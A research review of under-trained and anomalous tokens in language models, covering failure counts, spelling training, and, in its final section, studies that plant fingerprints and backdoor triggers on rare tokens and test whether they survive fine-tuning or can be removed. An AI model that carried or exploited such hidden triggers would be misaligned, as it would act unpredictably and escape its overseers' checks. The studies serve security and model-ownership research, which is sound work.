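
Gemma 4 provides a second pair of different sizes. The models' results on the three tests show where the larger models did better.

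| Type of failure | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Change | Gemma E4B | Gemma 31B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails repetition | 11,733 | 10,049 | −14% | 23,464 | 21,740 | −7% |
| Repeats but misspells | 4,846 | 3,439 | −29% | 11,688 | 7,820 | −33% |
| Fails only length | 5,447 | 2,390 | −56% | 13,135 | 6,485 | −51% |

The larger models had only slightly fewer repetition failures, but about half as many length-only failures, or fewer. This would be expected if most repetition failures come from poor rows or the tokenizer, which extra layers do little to improve, while the length test depends heavily on general ability. Land and Bartolo's counts for Llama 3 fell by a similar 17 per cent between the same two sizes. However, their counts for the first Gemma models fell by three quarters, so severe under-training can also vary greatly between models that share a vocabulary.

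Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token, failed on 35,261 tokens. Qwen3.6-27B, which uses all its weights for every token, failed on 31,040, and the newer Qwen3.8-27B failed on 29,451. Comparing the two 27-billion-weight models is the closest the data comes to a test of newer training with the same vocabulary and size. Total failures fell by 5 per cent from the older model to the newer one, and repetition failures fell by 3 per cent, so if Alibaba improved its post-training between the versions, the improvement did little for these tokens.

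The tokenizer still affects how many tokens are likely to be under-trained. Chizhov and colleagues looked at the 2 per cent of tokens that seemed least trained in three code-writing models. In Qwen2.5 Coder, 93 per cent of these were non-Latin words or characters, and in StarCoder2, 44 per cent were all or part of a variable or function name. Chizhov and colleagues then trained their own small models and traced tokens such as "PHPFHIR" to a single software project. When they changed the merging procedure to favour strings found in many projects, the number of under-trained tokens fell substantially.

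Rana, Menezes and colleagues (2025), in *MUTANT*, built two tokenizers from the same text that shared the first 90 per cent of their vocabulary. One filled the last tenth with more word fragments and the other with frequent phrases, such as "in the morning". When they trained billion-parameter models with each tokenizer, the version with phrases had far fewer tokens whose rows resembled those of deliberately unused tokens. They identified these tokens from the weights alone, so their result concerns under-training and may not carry over to behaviour.

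### The dispute over the definition

Tang and colleagues found that between 15.05 and 29.49 per cent of the tokens they count as anomalous failed only the length test. They argue that most of these failures are caused by the tokens themselves rather than by a general weakness at counting.

The comparison by size weakens that argument. A larger model with the same vocabulary avoids half of these failures but few of the repetition failures, which would be unexpected if the tokens were the main cause. The argument could still be partly right, since a larger model may also learn more about the spelling of rare tokens. Comparing tokens of the same length and script would help separate the two explanations. Without the length test, between 9.5 and 13.8 per cent of each vocabulary is still anomalous, so the dispute mainly affects how many tokens count as anomalous.

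The gap between all these figures and the counts of severely under-trained tokens is larger. The following table compares the tests on the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which both have 128,256-token vocabularies.

| What counts as a failure | Model | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% in every repetition prompt | Llama 3 8B | 556 | 0.43% |
| Wrong first token under all three repetition templates | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | at least 1,164 | at least 0.91% |
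| Wrong answer to one repetition test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 11,733 | 9.15% |
| Wrong answer in repetition or spelling | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 16,579 | 12.93% |
| Wrong answer in repetition, spelling or length | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 22,026 | 17.17% |

Part of the gap comes from the limited searches behind the first two rows. *GlitchMiner*'s search stopped after 2,000 tokens, with 568 failures in the first thousand and 596 in the second. It was still finding anomalous tokens at about the same rate, so the full number could be several times higher. The searches also left out tokens that ordinary text cannot produce, whereas Tang and colleagues tested them. In their spelling test, the model must list the individual bytes of incomplete byte sequences that do not decode into text.

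The rest of the gap arises because the tests measure different things. Suppose that a model asked to repeat a token gives the correct token a probability of 20 per cent and a similar word 60 per cent. Land and Bartolo would count the token as normal, because its probability is above 1 per cent. Tang and colleagues would count it as anomalous, because a model that always chooses the most likely token outputs the similar word. Conversely, a model may write the string correctly with several shorter tokens, as GPT-4 may have done with " davidjl". It then passes a test that compares text, although the probability of the single token may never reach 1 per cent.

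Land and Bartolo's test therefore mainly checks whether the model can read and produce a particular token at all. The three-test rule measures whether the model behaves correctly, so it picks up near-misses, gaps in the model's spelling knowledge, and refusals as well as poor rows.

In the earlier worked example of preference training, with β at 0.1, a correct answer with a starting probability of 1 per cent became almost certain, while one that started at one in a million remained very unlikely. Preference training may therefore be able to fix many of the tokens that fail only the broader tests, provided that the training examples include them. The few hundred tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed are much harder to fix.

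### Prompts and practical harm

Even the same rule can give very different counts. Li and colleagues' results for GlitchHunter on Mistral-7B-Instruct imply that their full search found about 1,016 anomalous tokens, or 3.2 per cent of the vocabulary. Tang and colleagues found 6,240 in version 0.2 of the model. Li and colleagues at one point describe their tokens as failures of the repetition test alone. If that is right, the comparable figure from Tang and colleagues is 3,058, which is still three times as high.

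The two groups may have tested different versions of Mistral, but the prompts probably explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues gave the model worked examples and the opening words of each answer. Tang and colleagues list instructions as short as "Repeat the string", and they require the answer to match the token byte for byte. A model could fail such a test by adding a remark or dropping a leading space. This could account for some of the failures, but it cannot be the usual outcome, since a large share of the tokens in any such vocabulary begin with a space and over 90 per cent of tokens pass the repetition test. Where worked examples are enough to produce the right answer, the model can evidently process the token, and the failure comes from how it responds to the instruction.

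Tang and colleagues' benchmark results also suggest that many anomalous tokens do little harm in ordinary reading. They tested the ten models on four standard benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. In 489 cases, the question contained an anomalous token for which they had a replacement. Before any replacement, the models answered 66.1 per cent of these correctly. Their average accuracy across the four benchmarks, weighted by each benchmark's share of the 489 cases, was 66.4 per cent, so on this rough comparison the tokens made almost no difference.

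The models did much worse when the answer depended on the token itself. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 anomalous tokens from each of five models and set three tasks: answering a question about something whose name contained the token, copying a sentence that contained it, and completing code that used it as an identifier. The models failed at least one task for 70.7 per cent of the tokens. Their accuracy was 39.5 per cent at copying and 52.6 per cent at using identifiers. Copying a sentence of up to 25 tokens exactly is harder than repeating one token, so ordinary tokens would cause some failures too. But the failure rates are high enough to matter to anyone who relies on a model to reproduce product names or code.

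### What the counts leave open

All ten models had gone through ordinary post-training and still failed on thousands of tokens, so developers cannot rely on such training to fix all the anomalous tokens in a vocabulary. But because Tang and colleagues tested no base models, their counts do not show how many failures post-training removed. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, failed on 17 per cent of tokens, which is an improvement only if its base model failed on more. Post-training may also have introduced some of the failures, such as refusals to repeat offensive words.

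Base models often ignore instructions, so a fair comparison with instruction-tuned models would need either worked examples in the prompts or a measure such as Land and Bartolo's threshold, since a model can give the right token a probability of 1 per cent without reliably following instructions. The comparison would also need to match results token by token, because the total number of failures could stay the same even if tuning repaired thousands of tokens and caused as many new failures.

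## Training experiments on spelling and letter counting

Language models also misspell and miscount letters in common words whose tokens have well-trained rows. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "book" and "cook", which GPT-4o's tokenizer numbers 3092 and 171691. The model can't tell from these numbers that the words differ by one letter. To spell a token, it must have learned which characters the token contains and in what order. To count the r's in "girlfriend", which GPT-4o reads as "girl" and "friend", it has to know that each token contains one r and then add.

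Ordinary text does little to teach models which letters a word contains. *The Strawberry Problem* (Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues, 2025) points out that people rarely write this down, because any reader can see it. *CUTE* (2024), a benchmark of letter-level tasks, likewise notes that models can only infer the characters from context during training. Misspellings, rhymes, alphabetical lists and word games provide some indirect evidence, but a short program can provide direct evidence by generating any number of correct spelling examples.

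### Letters in the embedding rows

Researchers look for stored spelling with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's internal numbers. Watkins and Joseph Bloom trained linear probes on GPT-J's embedding rows, and *′ petertodd’’s last stand* reports that the probes predicted a token's first letter with over 97 per cent accuracy. GPT-J also uses this information. When Watkins pushed the row for " broccoli" away from the probe's direction for B, GPT-J began to answer that the word started with R.

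Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, trained probes to identify each letter of a token, using 90 per cent of a set of tokens for training and the rest for testing. In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the probes identified the first letter of unseen tokens more than 80 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell with each later position. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, tested only whether a token contains a given letter, where guessing would score 50 per cent. After they controlled for token length, accuracy was 84.0 per cent with GPT-J's embedding rows and 75.5 per cent with GPT-2's.

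Sato and Sasano also trained small models on altered text to find out where spelling knowledge comes from. A model trained on normal text scored 66.7 per cent on the same probe. Replacing each token's string with a fixed random one, which keeps the grammar but breaks the link between spelling and meaning, lowered the score to 53.8 per cent. Models evidently learn some spelling from patterns such as the letters that words with related meanings often share.

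The tokenizer's merges also make the order of tokens slightly informative about their letters. If the tokenizer merges b and c early, a token ending in b will seldom come directly before one starting with c. With a specially designed tokenizer and random letters, the probe still scored 62.4 per cent, but its score fell to 50.1 per cent when Sato and Sasano shuffled the token identities after tokenization.

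Both sources depend on the token occurring in text. If an under-trained token's row is still at its random starting value, it contains no information about the token's letters, so later layers cannot work out the spelling from it. Teaching the model to spell other tokens cannot supply this information. The training examples have to include the token itself or show its letters in the prompt.

### Stored but unused

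Models can spell many tokens whose later letters the probes could not recover from the embedding. Given three worked examples, Llama 3 8B correctly spelled 94.41 per cent of the 19,724 tokens that Hiraoka and Inui tested, while Amber, an open model of similar size, correctly spelled 58.86 per cent of the 6,130 tokens tested on it. These were easy tokens, each a space followed by at least five lowercase letters. In Llama 3, the letters became much easier to read from the internal state just before the halfway point of the network, which suggests that the feed-forward and attention layers hold part of the spelling knowledge.

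In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) separated what a model stores about a word from what it works out when asked. They tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They probed a word's own tokens in a sentence that asked nothing about the word, then probed the position where the model was about to answer a question. About 70 per cent of the letter information in the word's tokens was already in the embedding, and larger models did not reliably store more of it. The question added a second signal in the later layers, and this signal grew with model size.

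The smallest models did not carry all the information they had stored at the word forward to the answer. For a word's last letter, the probe on Qwen3-0.6B beat a simple baseline by 0.307 at the word but by only 0.257 at the answer. In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, the margin was 0.344 at the word and rose to 0.434 at the answer. Linear probes could barely read word length from the word's tokens, and length became readable only once the model was asked for it. This fits the vocabulary-wide results for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, in which the larger models had about half as many length-only failures as the smaller ones but nearly as many repetition failures.

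Even information that reaches a model's later layers may not affect its answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models counted letters about as well as random guessing, which would score 33 per cent. The Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" to almost everything, while the Llama models spread their answers evenly. The study concludes that the networks encode the count early and suppress it later. If so, the problem is fairly easy to fix by fine-tuning, which needs to change only how the model uses information it already has.

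### Training on letter counts and spellings

A model could score higher after training for several reasons. It may have learned a general skill, which would carry over to letters and tokens outside the training examples. It may have memorised the letters of each token it saw. Or it may have learned a workaround, such as writing the word out before answering.

Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on English words labelled with the number of r's in each, then tested it on 7,790 other words. The failure rate fell from 15.25 to 0.74 per cent. They repeated the experiment with the letters a and m, and tested each tuned model on all three letters.

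| Model | Failures counting "r" | Failures counting "a" | Failures counting "m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Tuned on "r" | 0.74% | 12.62% | 1.60% |
| Tuned on "a" | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Tuned on "m" | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

Most of the tokens in the new test words had probably already appeared in the training words. The number of r's in a word is the sum of the numbers in its tokens, so a model that had memorised the count for each token would also do well on new words made from the same tokens. Conde and colleagues think GPT-4o learned roughly this.

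Memorised counts of r cannot explain why failures on m fell from 11.77 to 1.60 per cent, since the training examples included no counts of m. GPT-4o must already have encoded much of the spelling, and the training led it to use that information. But the skill was far from fully general, because neither the model trained on r nor the one trained on m got noticeably better at counting a. Some of the gain on m may also have come from answering 0 or 1 more often, which would help more with m than with a because m is much less common. Conde and colleagues report only overall failure rates, so this possibility remains open.

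Training on the spelling of the whole vocabulary gave smaller gains. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Character-Level Understanding in LLMs through Token Internal Structure Learning*, made an exercise from each token in Llama 3.1's vocabulary that forms valid text. The model had to list the token's characters with their positions, starting from the end, so "girl" became 4: l, 3: r, 2: i, 1: g. The first number is the token's length, so the model has to get the length right before it lists any characters. They mixed these exercises with ordinary assistant training for the 8-billion-weight base model and compared the result with a model given only the ordinary training.

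Averaged over eight test sets in several languages, accuracy rose from 34.62 to 38.57 per cent at counting a character, from 24.48 to 31.59 per cent at stating length, and from 9.29 to 18.74 per cent at counting distinct characters. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. The exercises covered nearly every token in the vocabulary, so they can't show whether the model would have learned to spell a token they left out. The results suggest that training on a list of spellings is of limited use for other tasks, because the model still miscounted in most cases.

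### Showing the model other ways to cut a word

Sims and colleagues taught spelling indirectly with StochasTok, a method that randomly replaces some tokens in ordinary training text with two shorter ones that make up the same string, so the model sometimes reads "example" as "exam" and "ple". The number of replacements is typically about a tenth of the number of tokens. The vocabulary stays the same, and the developer can switch the method off afterwards.

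They then fine-tuned models on word games such as "Which word has the most letter 'n's?", using normal tokenization. A 50-million-weight model pre-trained with random splitting soon answered almost perfectly, while an otherwise identical model with ordinary pre-training never reached high accuracy. Fine-tuning on the games was therefore not enough to teach the second model which letters its tokens contain. GPT-4o probably did better in Conde and colleagues' experiment because it had already learned most of its tokens' letters.

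Pre-training from scratch with random splitting was unnecessary. After 30,000 ordinary training steps, the small model needed only 2,000 more with random splitting to learn the games nearly perfectly. GPT-2 improved greatly after 7,000 additional steps with random splitting, while the same number of steps with normal tokenization had no effect.

The models could also answer kinds of question they had not been trained on. Some games ask which word contains, starts with or ends with a given string. In one experiment, the string was at most half the length of the word in training and more than half in the test. The model with random splitting still scored almost perfectly, while the ordinary one did clearly worse than on the familiar questions. This is good evidence of a skill that extends to new kinds of question, but it does not show that the skill extends to new tokens.

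Random splitting might also help some anomalous tokens. The fragment " practition" rarely appears in GPT-2's input because the tokenizer nearly always merges it into " practitioner". Splitting the longer token would make the fragment appear in normal text and train its single embedding row. Splitting would not help " SolidGoldMagikarp" if the training text doesn't contain the name.

### The cost of learning each token's letters

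Cosma and colleagues measured how long models take to learn spelling when they have to learn it separately for each token. They trained small models from scratch on 19 text-editing tasks, 12 of them involving letters, such as removing every r or reversing each word. The words were random strings, so a model couldn't use the spelling of one to work out the spelling of another.

Performance on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. With 8,192 four-letter tokens, a model with 150 million weights began to succeed after 81,000 training steps, and one with 45 million began to succeed after 180,000. A model with 10 million weights had not succeeded after 750,000 steps. When Cosma and colleagues added a small module that gave this smallest model direct access to the letters, it began to succeed after 77,000 steps.

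They explain the delay with a theory of networks in which each learned fact links a token to a letter, and the skill appears once enough links exist. For a vocabulary of V tokens with k letters each, the theory predicts that the number of steps grows in proportion to

√(V · k).

Doubling the vocabulary should therefore multiply the training time by about 1.41. In the experiments, the factor was 1.44 for the 45-million-weight model and 1.36 for the larger one. Learning is harder on real text because some tokens are very rare. The ordinary small model did not learn the letter tasks at all on Wikipedia sentences split by the GPT-2 and Llama 2 tokenizers.

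### Reinforcement learning

Letter tasks suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. In *TASE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on generated exercises in English, Chinese and Korean. The ten task types include counting the parts of a word or character, building a sentence of a set length and recognising letters drawn as dots. A reward for fully correct answers raised the average score from 11.72 to 16.08 per cent, and one that gave partial credit raised it to 20.40 per cent.

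Gains varied widely between tasks. With partial credit, accuracy rose from 23.9 to 49.9 per cent at counting how often an item occurs in a text, and from 20.6 to 32.3 per cent at counting the parts of a word or character. On a task that requires reordering a sequence so that no item keeps a neighbour, the model scored 0.17 per cent both before and after training. At that rate, training rarely samples a correct answer to reward. Severely anomalous tokens present the same difficulty.

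Most of the test questions came from the same generator as the training exercises, so the results show that the model improved at the tasks it practised, but they don't show that it got better at working with letters in general.

### Spelling the word out and running code

A model can count the r's in a word by first writing the word with a space between the letters, instead of recalling the number. Each letter is then a separate token in its context, and the model only has to count those tokens. This works as long as the model can spell the word correctly.

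Step-by-step reasoning makes this detour possible, but the benefit varies. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, instructing o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to reason step by step raised its average from 24.56 to 37.27 per cent. The same instructions raised the untrained Qwen2.5-14B's average only from 11.72 to 13.69 per cent, a smaller gain than it made from reinforcement learning.

The best 2025 models were strong on some of these tasks and weak on others. OpenAI's o3 averaged 65.6 per cent across the ten tasks in *TASE*, compared with 89.2 per cent for people. It scored 96.4 per cent at counting how often an item occurs in a text, above the human average of 89.1, but only 75.5 per cent at counting the parts of words and characters, compared with 98.2 for people. The open models that Tang and colleagues tested in October 2026 correctly stated the length of at least 80 per cent of their tokens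 but failed on thousands.

A model can also work around the problem by writing a short program to process the letters. *StringLLM* (2024) fine-tuned three open models and measured their accuracy at processing strings this way.

| Model | Multilingual text | Hashes | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.3% → 82.5% | 52.7% → 88.0% | 14.5% → 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32.5% → 83.2% | 31.6% → 90.3% | 14.1% → 74.2% |
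| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% → 79.8% | 42.6% → 85.6% | 21.8% → 66.9% |

These are among the largest improvements from any training on letter tasks, but they show that the models became better at writing programs, not that they learned their tokens' letters. Using a program is also least reliable for anomalous tokens. Unless the software passes the user's text directly to the program, the model has to copy the string into its code, which it cannot do with a severely under-trained token. For example, a model that reads " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" would write a correct program but use it to count the letters of "distribute".

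### Does tokenization set a hard limit?

Llama 3 8B can spell most ordinary tokens, which shows that training can teach a model much of the spelling that tokenization hides. A token's number completely determines its spelling, so the spellings to be learned form a finite list. For Llama 3's 128,256 tokens, at perhaps seven characters each, the list would contain about 900,000 characters, far fewer than the model's eight billion weights. *StringLLM* argues that tokenization leaves language models with a fundamental lack of understanding of strings, and Zhao and colleagues call a similar idea "tokenizer blindness". Taken literally, both descriptions are too strong.

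Tokenization makes some tasks harder. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) found that models were worse at locating a character when it lay inside a longer token. Their accuracy at counting a letter, however, depended strongly on how many times it occurred and less on how the tokenizer had split the word. Errors that grow with the count suggest a weakness at counting itself.

Giving models access to spelling also solves only part of the problem. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) built each token's spelling into its embedding, which improved letter counting by 14.8 per cent and finding the letter at a given position by 5.9 per cent. But when asked to reverse a word, the models kept writing it forwards, giving "wheat" instead of "taehw", because they had not learned how to reverse the letters.

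The most informative experiment would train a model to spell part of its vocabulary and test it on the remaining tokens. Conde and colleagues held out words, Sims and colleagues held out a type of question, and Xu and colleagues held out none of the usable vocabulary. Hiraoka and Inui did test their probes on unseen tokens, and the probes' success with first letters suggests that models store at least some spelling in the same way across many tokens. A model trained to spell half of its well-used tokens would therefore probably improve on the other half. The training should help little with tokens whose embedding rows were never updated in pre-training, because those rows contain no spelling information for the model to use.

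## Experiments that attach new behaviour to rare tokens

Researchers who study an existing anomalous token rarely know what the model had learned about it before post-training. They can avoid this problem by training a model to respond to a rare token in a fixed and otherwise improbable way, then training it on something else and checking whether the response remains.

Some of these experiments are meant to protect a developer's ownership of a model. The developer trains the model to give a secret reply to a secret input, a pair called a fingerprint, and can later send the input to a suspected copy to check whether it gives the same reply. Other experiments come from security research, where the planted response is called a backdoor and the input that sets it off is called a trigger.

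### Giving a rare token a new response

Fine-tuning can give under-trained tokens a new response if the training examples contain them. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *UTF* by fingerprinting models, which means training each one to give a secret reply to a secret input. They used Land and Bartolo's ranking to find the 2 per cent of each model's vocabulary that looked least trained. The input was a random string of 11 to 15 of these tokens, and the reply was a string of five. They fine-tuned all the model's weights on this single pair for 30 passes, which took 6 to 26 minutes.

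All four models that Cai and colleagues tried, each with about seven billion weights, learned the reply. Before this training, the models would almost never have produced its tokens. A short run of fine-tuning was evidently enough to make those tokens the most likely output, at least in one memorised order. The researchers did not test whether the models could now repeat or spell the tokens individually.

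The same procedure with tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary worked on Llama 2 and AmberChat but failed on Vicuna and Gemma. Another control, which mixed Chinese and Japanese characters with arbitrary tokens, worked on all four models. Cai and colleagues suggest that well-established tokens are harder to link to a new reply than under-trained ones. This is plausible, but they trained only one pair per model in each condition, which is too few to establish it.

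Some models also gave the secret reply to inputs other than the exact training input. Llama 2 gave it to 28 of 500 random token strings and Vicuna to 14, while the other two models gave it to none. With the mixed-character fingerprint, Llama 2 gave the reply to every random string, so it had apparently learned to respond this way to any meaningless string rather than to particular tokens.

Because Cai and colleagues trained all the weights, their results do not show whether the tokens' own rows or the rest of the network learned the response. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) added a new token to three open models with 27 to 32 billion weights and trained only its rows, which began as copies of the rows for "thing". The training questions drew on about a thousand pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer had an undesirable trait, such as reckless advice about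 extreme sports, and the other did not. The model had to name the trait with the new token, identify whether an answer showed it, and produce it on request. In a pilot with two smaller models, 17 of 18 runs met the thresholds for recognising and comparing the trait in new answers.

Training can therefore give a token's rows a usable meaning while every other weight stays fixed. However, this took 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻³, about a hundred times a typical fine-tuning rate. When Africa and Holmes lowered the rate to 10⁻⁴, three of six test cases fell below the consistency threshold. At ordinary fine-tuning rates, much of the learning may have to happen in the shared layers.

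Cai and colleagues note that earlier attempts to add fingerprints by training only the embedding layer often failed. The reason may be that a new embedding can trigger behaviour the network already has, such as giving reckless advice, but no existing behaviour would produce a fingerprint's arbitrary secret reply.

*Bit-level BPE* (2025) reports a failure on a larger scale. The researchers added tokens to Llama 2, copied their rows from existing tokens, and fine-tuned the model with LoRA on a set of nine million Japanese examples. After 20,000 steps, the model still produced nothing meaningful. They suggest that some copied rows were severely under-trained, which would have caused large errors early on and damaged the rest of the model. The new tokenization also changed the model's input throughout training, so the copied rows may not be the only cause.

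### Later training without the token

A planted response usually survives later training that omits its input. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned their fingerprinted Llama 2 model separately on school maths problems, general instructions, ChatGPT conversations and a multilingual collection, and it still gave the planted response after each run. They report that the fingerprints in Vicuna and AmberChat also survived, but give no result for Gemma.

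If the later data omitted the tokens in the secret input, their embedding rows got no gradient. The five reply tokens were a harder test because training pushed their output rows down, but evidently too weakly to undo the reply. However, the 100 per cent survival rate is for a single fingerprint. A fingerprint with only an even chance of surviving each run would still survive four independent runs about 6 per cent of the time.

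Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, worked at a much larger scale, planting up to 24,576 fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B. Each fingerprint paired a 16-token input with a one-token reply. They then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and answers, and counted how many of the planted replies were still the model's first choice.

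Some replies were random tokens. Others were plausible but uncommon continuations, chosen from just outside the most likely tokens that together held 80 per cent of the probability. While planting the fingerprints, the researchers could protect the model's general abilities by repeatedly averaging its weights with the original ones and mixing in ordinary text. The table shows the results for 1,024 fingerprints whose inputs were English sentences.

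| Secret reply | General abilities protected | Replies surviving fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random token | no | 39.8% |
| Random token | yes | 8.9% |
| Plausible continuation | no | 97.1% |
| Plausible continuation | yes | 77% |

The plausible replies had an average probability of 1.4 per cent before planting, while a random token would normally start far lower. Replies that started with a higher probability lasted much longer. The same may be true of repairs to anomalous tokens, so a correct answer that fine-tuning has raised from one in a million could be easier to lose than one that started at 1 per cent. This is an extrapolation, because Nasery and colleagues studied secret replies, not correct repetitions.

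Random replies survived later training better when the inputs were random strings of words than when they were English sentences. The strings consisted largely of ordinary words, such as "tennis", "blame" and "therapist", which could easily occur in the later training data, so untouched embedding rows can't be the whole explanation. The replies seem to survive as long as the later data contains nothing resembling the combination of words, because training then does little to change the model's response to it.

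Several conditions made losses more common:

- **More fingerprints.** The model kept 77 per cent of 1,024 protected fingerprints, but only a little over 60 per cent of 8,192. With more to learn, it gave each reply a lower probability, so less change was needed to dislodge it.
- **More training data, or more similar data.** Survival fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of Alpaca examples. A set of maths problems caused fewer losses than Alpaca, whose prompts are closer to the English sentences used as inputs.
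- **Merging with another model.** After an equal average with the weights of Meta's instruction-tuned version, 61 per cent of 1,024 fingerprints remained. When the fingerprinted model supplied only a fifth of the average, about 10 per cent did.
- **A change in the surrounding text.** Adding an instruction before the secret input cut the success rate from 99.2 to 55.1 per cent without changing any weights. Planting the fingerprints with a variety of such instructions restored it to 98.5 per cent.

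The last result matters when checking a repair, since a response can disappear from a test because the prompt has changed, then return when a user words the request differently.

The length of the input may also matter. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers planted fingerprints in 11 models and fine-tuned them further into 51 versions. Long fingerprints survived well, but with methods that relied on a short trigger, the models learned the response less reliably and lost it more often. The results for long strings may therefore not apply to an anomalous token, which is only one token long.

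### Changing a single embedding row

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used single rare words such as "cf" and "mn" as triggers. They expected fine-tuning to overwrite a trigger placed on a common word, but to give the embedding rows of rare words almost no gradient. In BERT, Google's 2018 language model, they replaced each trigger's row with the average of the rows for ten words associated with positive reviews. They then trained the whole model to classify any sentence containing a trigger as positive. After fine-tuning on clean film reviews, the model still misclassified every negative test sentence that contained a trigger.

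Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, changed only one word's embedding row. They adjusted the row, keeping its length fixed, until BERT gave the chosen label to sentences containing the word. Then they fine-tuned the model for three passes on clean reviews. For comparison, they planted a backdoor by training all the weights. The table shows how often the trigger still worked after fine-tuning. SST-2 contains short sentences from film reviews, and IMDb contains full reviews.

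| Data for planting | Data for later fine-tuning | One row changed | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 100% | 100% |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 100% | 94.16% |
| IMDb | IMDb | 98.84% | 98.59% |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 98.33% | 34.60% |

The altered row kept working in every case. The whole-model version was less reliable, and its results vary between studies. When the behaviour was planted using IMDb and the model was then fine-tuned on SST-2, Kurita and colleagues measured only 14.5 per cent, whereas Yang and colleagues measured 94.16 per cent. Both studies used a small model that only had to choose between two labels, which is far easier than writing text. Still, the studies are good evidence that fine-tuning can leave the effect of a single unusual row almost intact.

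*When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a developer moves tokens from one modern language model's vocabulary to another's. The researchers designed a row for one added token that made the receiving model output it often in unrelated answers. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning suppressed the token mainly on prompts like those in the training data. With each of three common training sets, the model still output the token frequently on other kinds of prompt. Averaging the model's weights with those of a clean version left the row unchanged.

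In this case, post-training could reduce a symptom in familiar contexts without altering its source. The same may have happened with the gambling phrases in OpenAI's models. However, the planted row was deliberately extreme, so this result does not show how often this happens naturally.

Africa and Holmes also tested what happens when a token's rows are removed. After teaching the new token its meaning, they froze its rows and fine-tuned the model with LoRA on a mix of clean examples and examples of the trait. The token preceded every trait example as an instruction, to tie the trait to a token that users cannot type. They then removed the token's rows. When a user asked for reckless sports advice in plain English, Qwen gave misaligned answers to other questions 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for a version trained with an English instruction.

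When the researchers restored the rows, the trait returned. The other weights still held it, and removing the rows had removed only the input that triggered it. Removing the token failed to suppress two of the other traits they tested, harassment and agreement with users' wrong answers.

### Training that removes a planted response

Behaviour tied to a trigger has survived safety training in earlier experiments, but *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that usually removes it, even when the trigger is unknown. The researchers planted a second, known trigger in models that already had one. This alone erased about 56 per cent of the original behaviours in 115 experiments. Training the models to behave normally when the second trigger appeared then removed almost all the rest. In one model they examined closely, signs of the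 original trigger remained in the middle layers although the model's answers were normal.

Training can therefore erase a response even when the training data does not include its trigger. However, the second round of training closely resembled the first, with the same kinds of task and response. When both triggers were of one type, such as two place names, the original behaviour never survived unchanged. Ordinary assistant training is unlikely to resemble an anomalous token's failures so closely.

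Knowing the token can make removal much easier. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), researchers recovered a backdoor's trigger token and used it to build a weight edit that removed the backdoor. Every alternative they tried failed.

A planted fact can also disappear quickly. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) describes a model whose weights had been edited to make it answer "Apple" instead of "Microsoft", which it did with a probability of 99.2 per cent. After one and a half passes of fine-tuning, "Apple" was no longer among the three most likely answers. Knowledge from the model's original training lasted better. The edited fact concerned ordinary words, so later training could more easily change the parts of the network that produced it than it could change a rare token's row.

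Even when a response disappears, the weights that caused it may be almost unchanged. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models so that they stopped refusing requests or gave shorter answers. Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF could restore the original behaviour, especially when the training pushed strongly against the edited behaviour. On average, the training reversed only 0.4 per cent of the edit itself, so the models had learned to compensate for it elsewhere.

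A model could likewise learn to compensate for a poor embedding row. But the edits in this experiment affected a great many answers, so training constantly pushed the model to counteract them. There is no such pressure when the network never looks up the row during training.

### How far the comparison holds

These experiments train the model to give a planted response, whereas a typical under-trained token fails because the model has learned too little about it. The experiments are therefore most informative about failures that are learned associations, such as the substitution of "werden" for "wurden". They may understate how long those failures last, because the model's original knowledge outlasted edited knowledge under fine-tuning.

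Later training that omits an under-trained token also leaves its embedding row unchanged, but the visible failure may be less stable than a planted reply. Researchers train a planted reply until it is far more likely than any alternative. In some natural failures, such as that of the question-mark token in davinci-instruct-beta, the top outputs seem to be almost equally likely, so a small change in the shared layers could change which one the model produces. Other natural failures are better established, such as GPT-3's wrong words for " SolidGoldMagikarp", which were already the most likely outputs in the base model.

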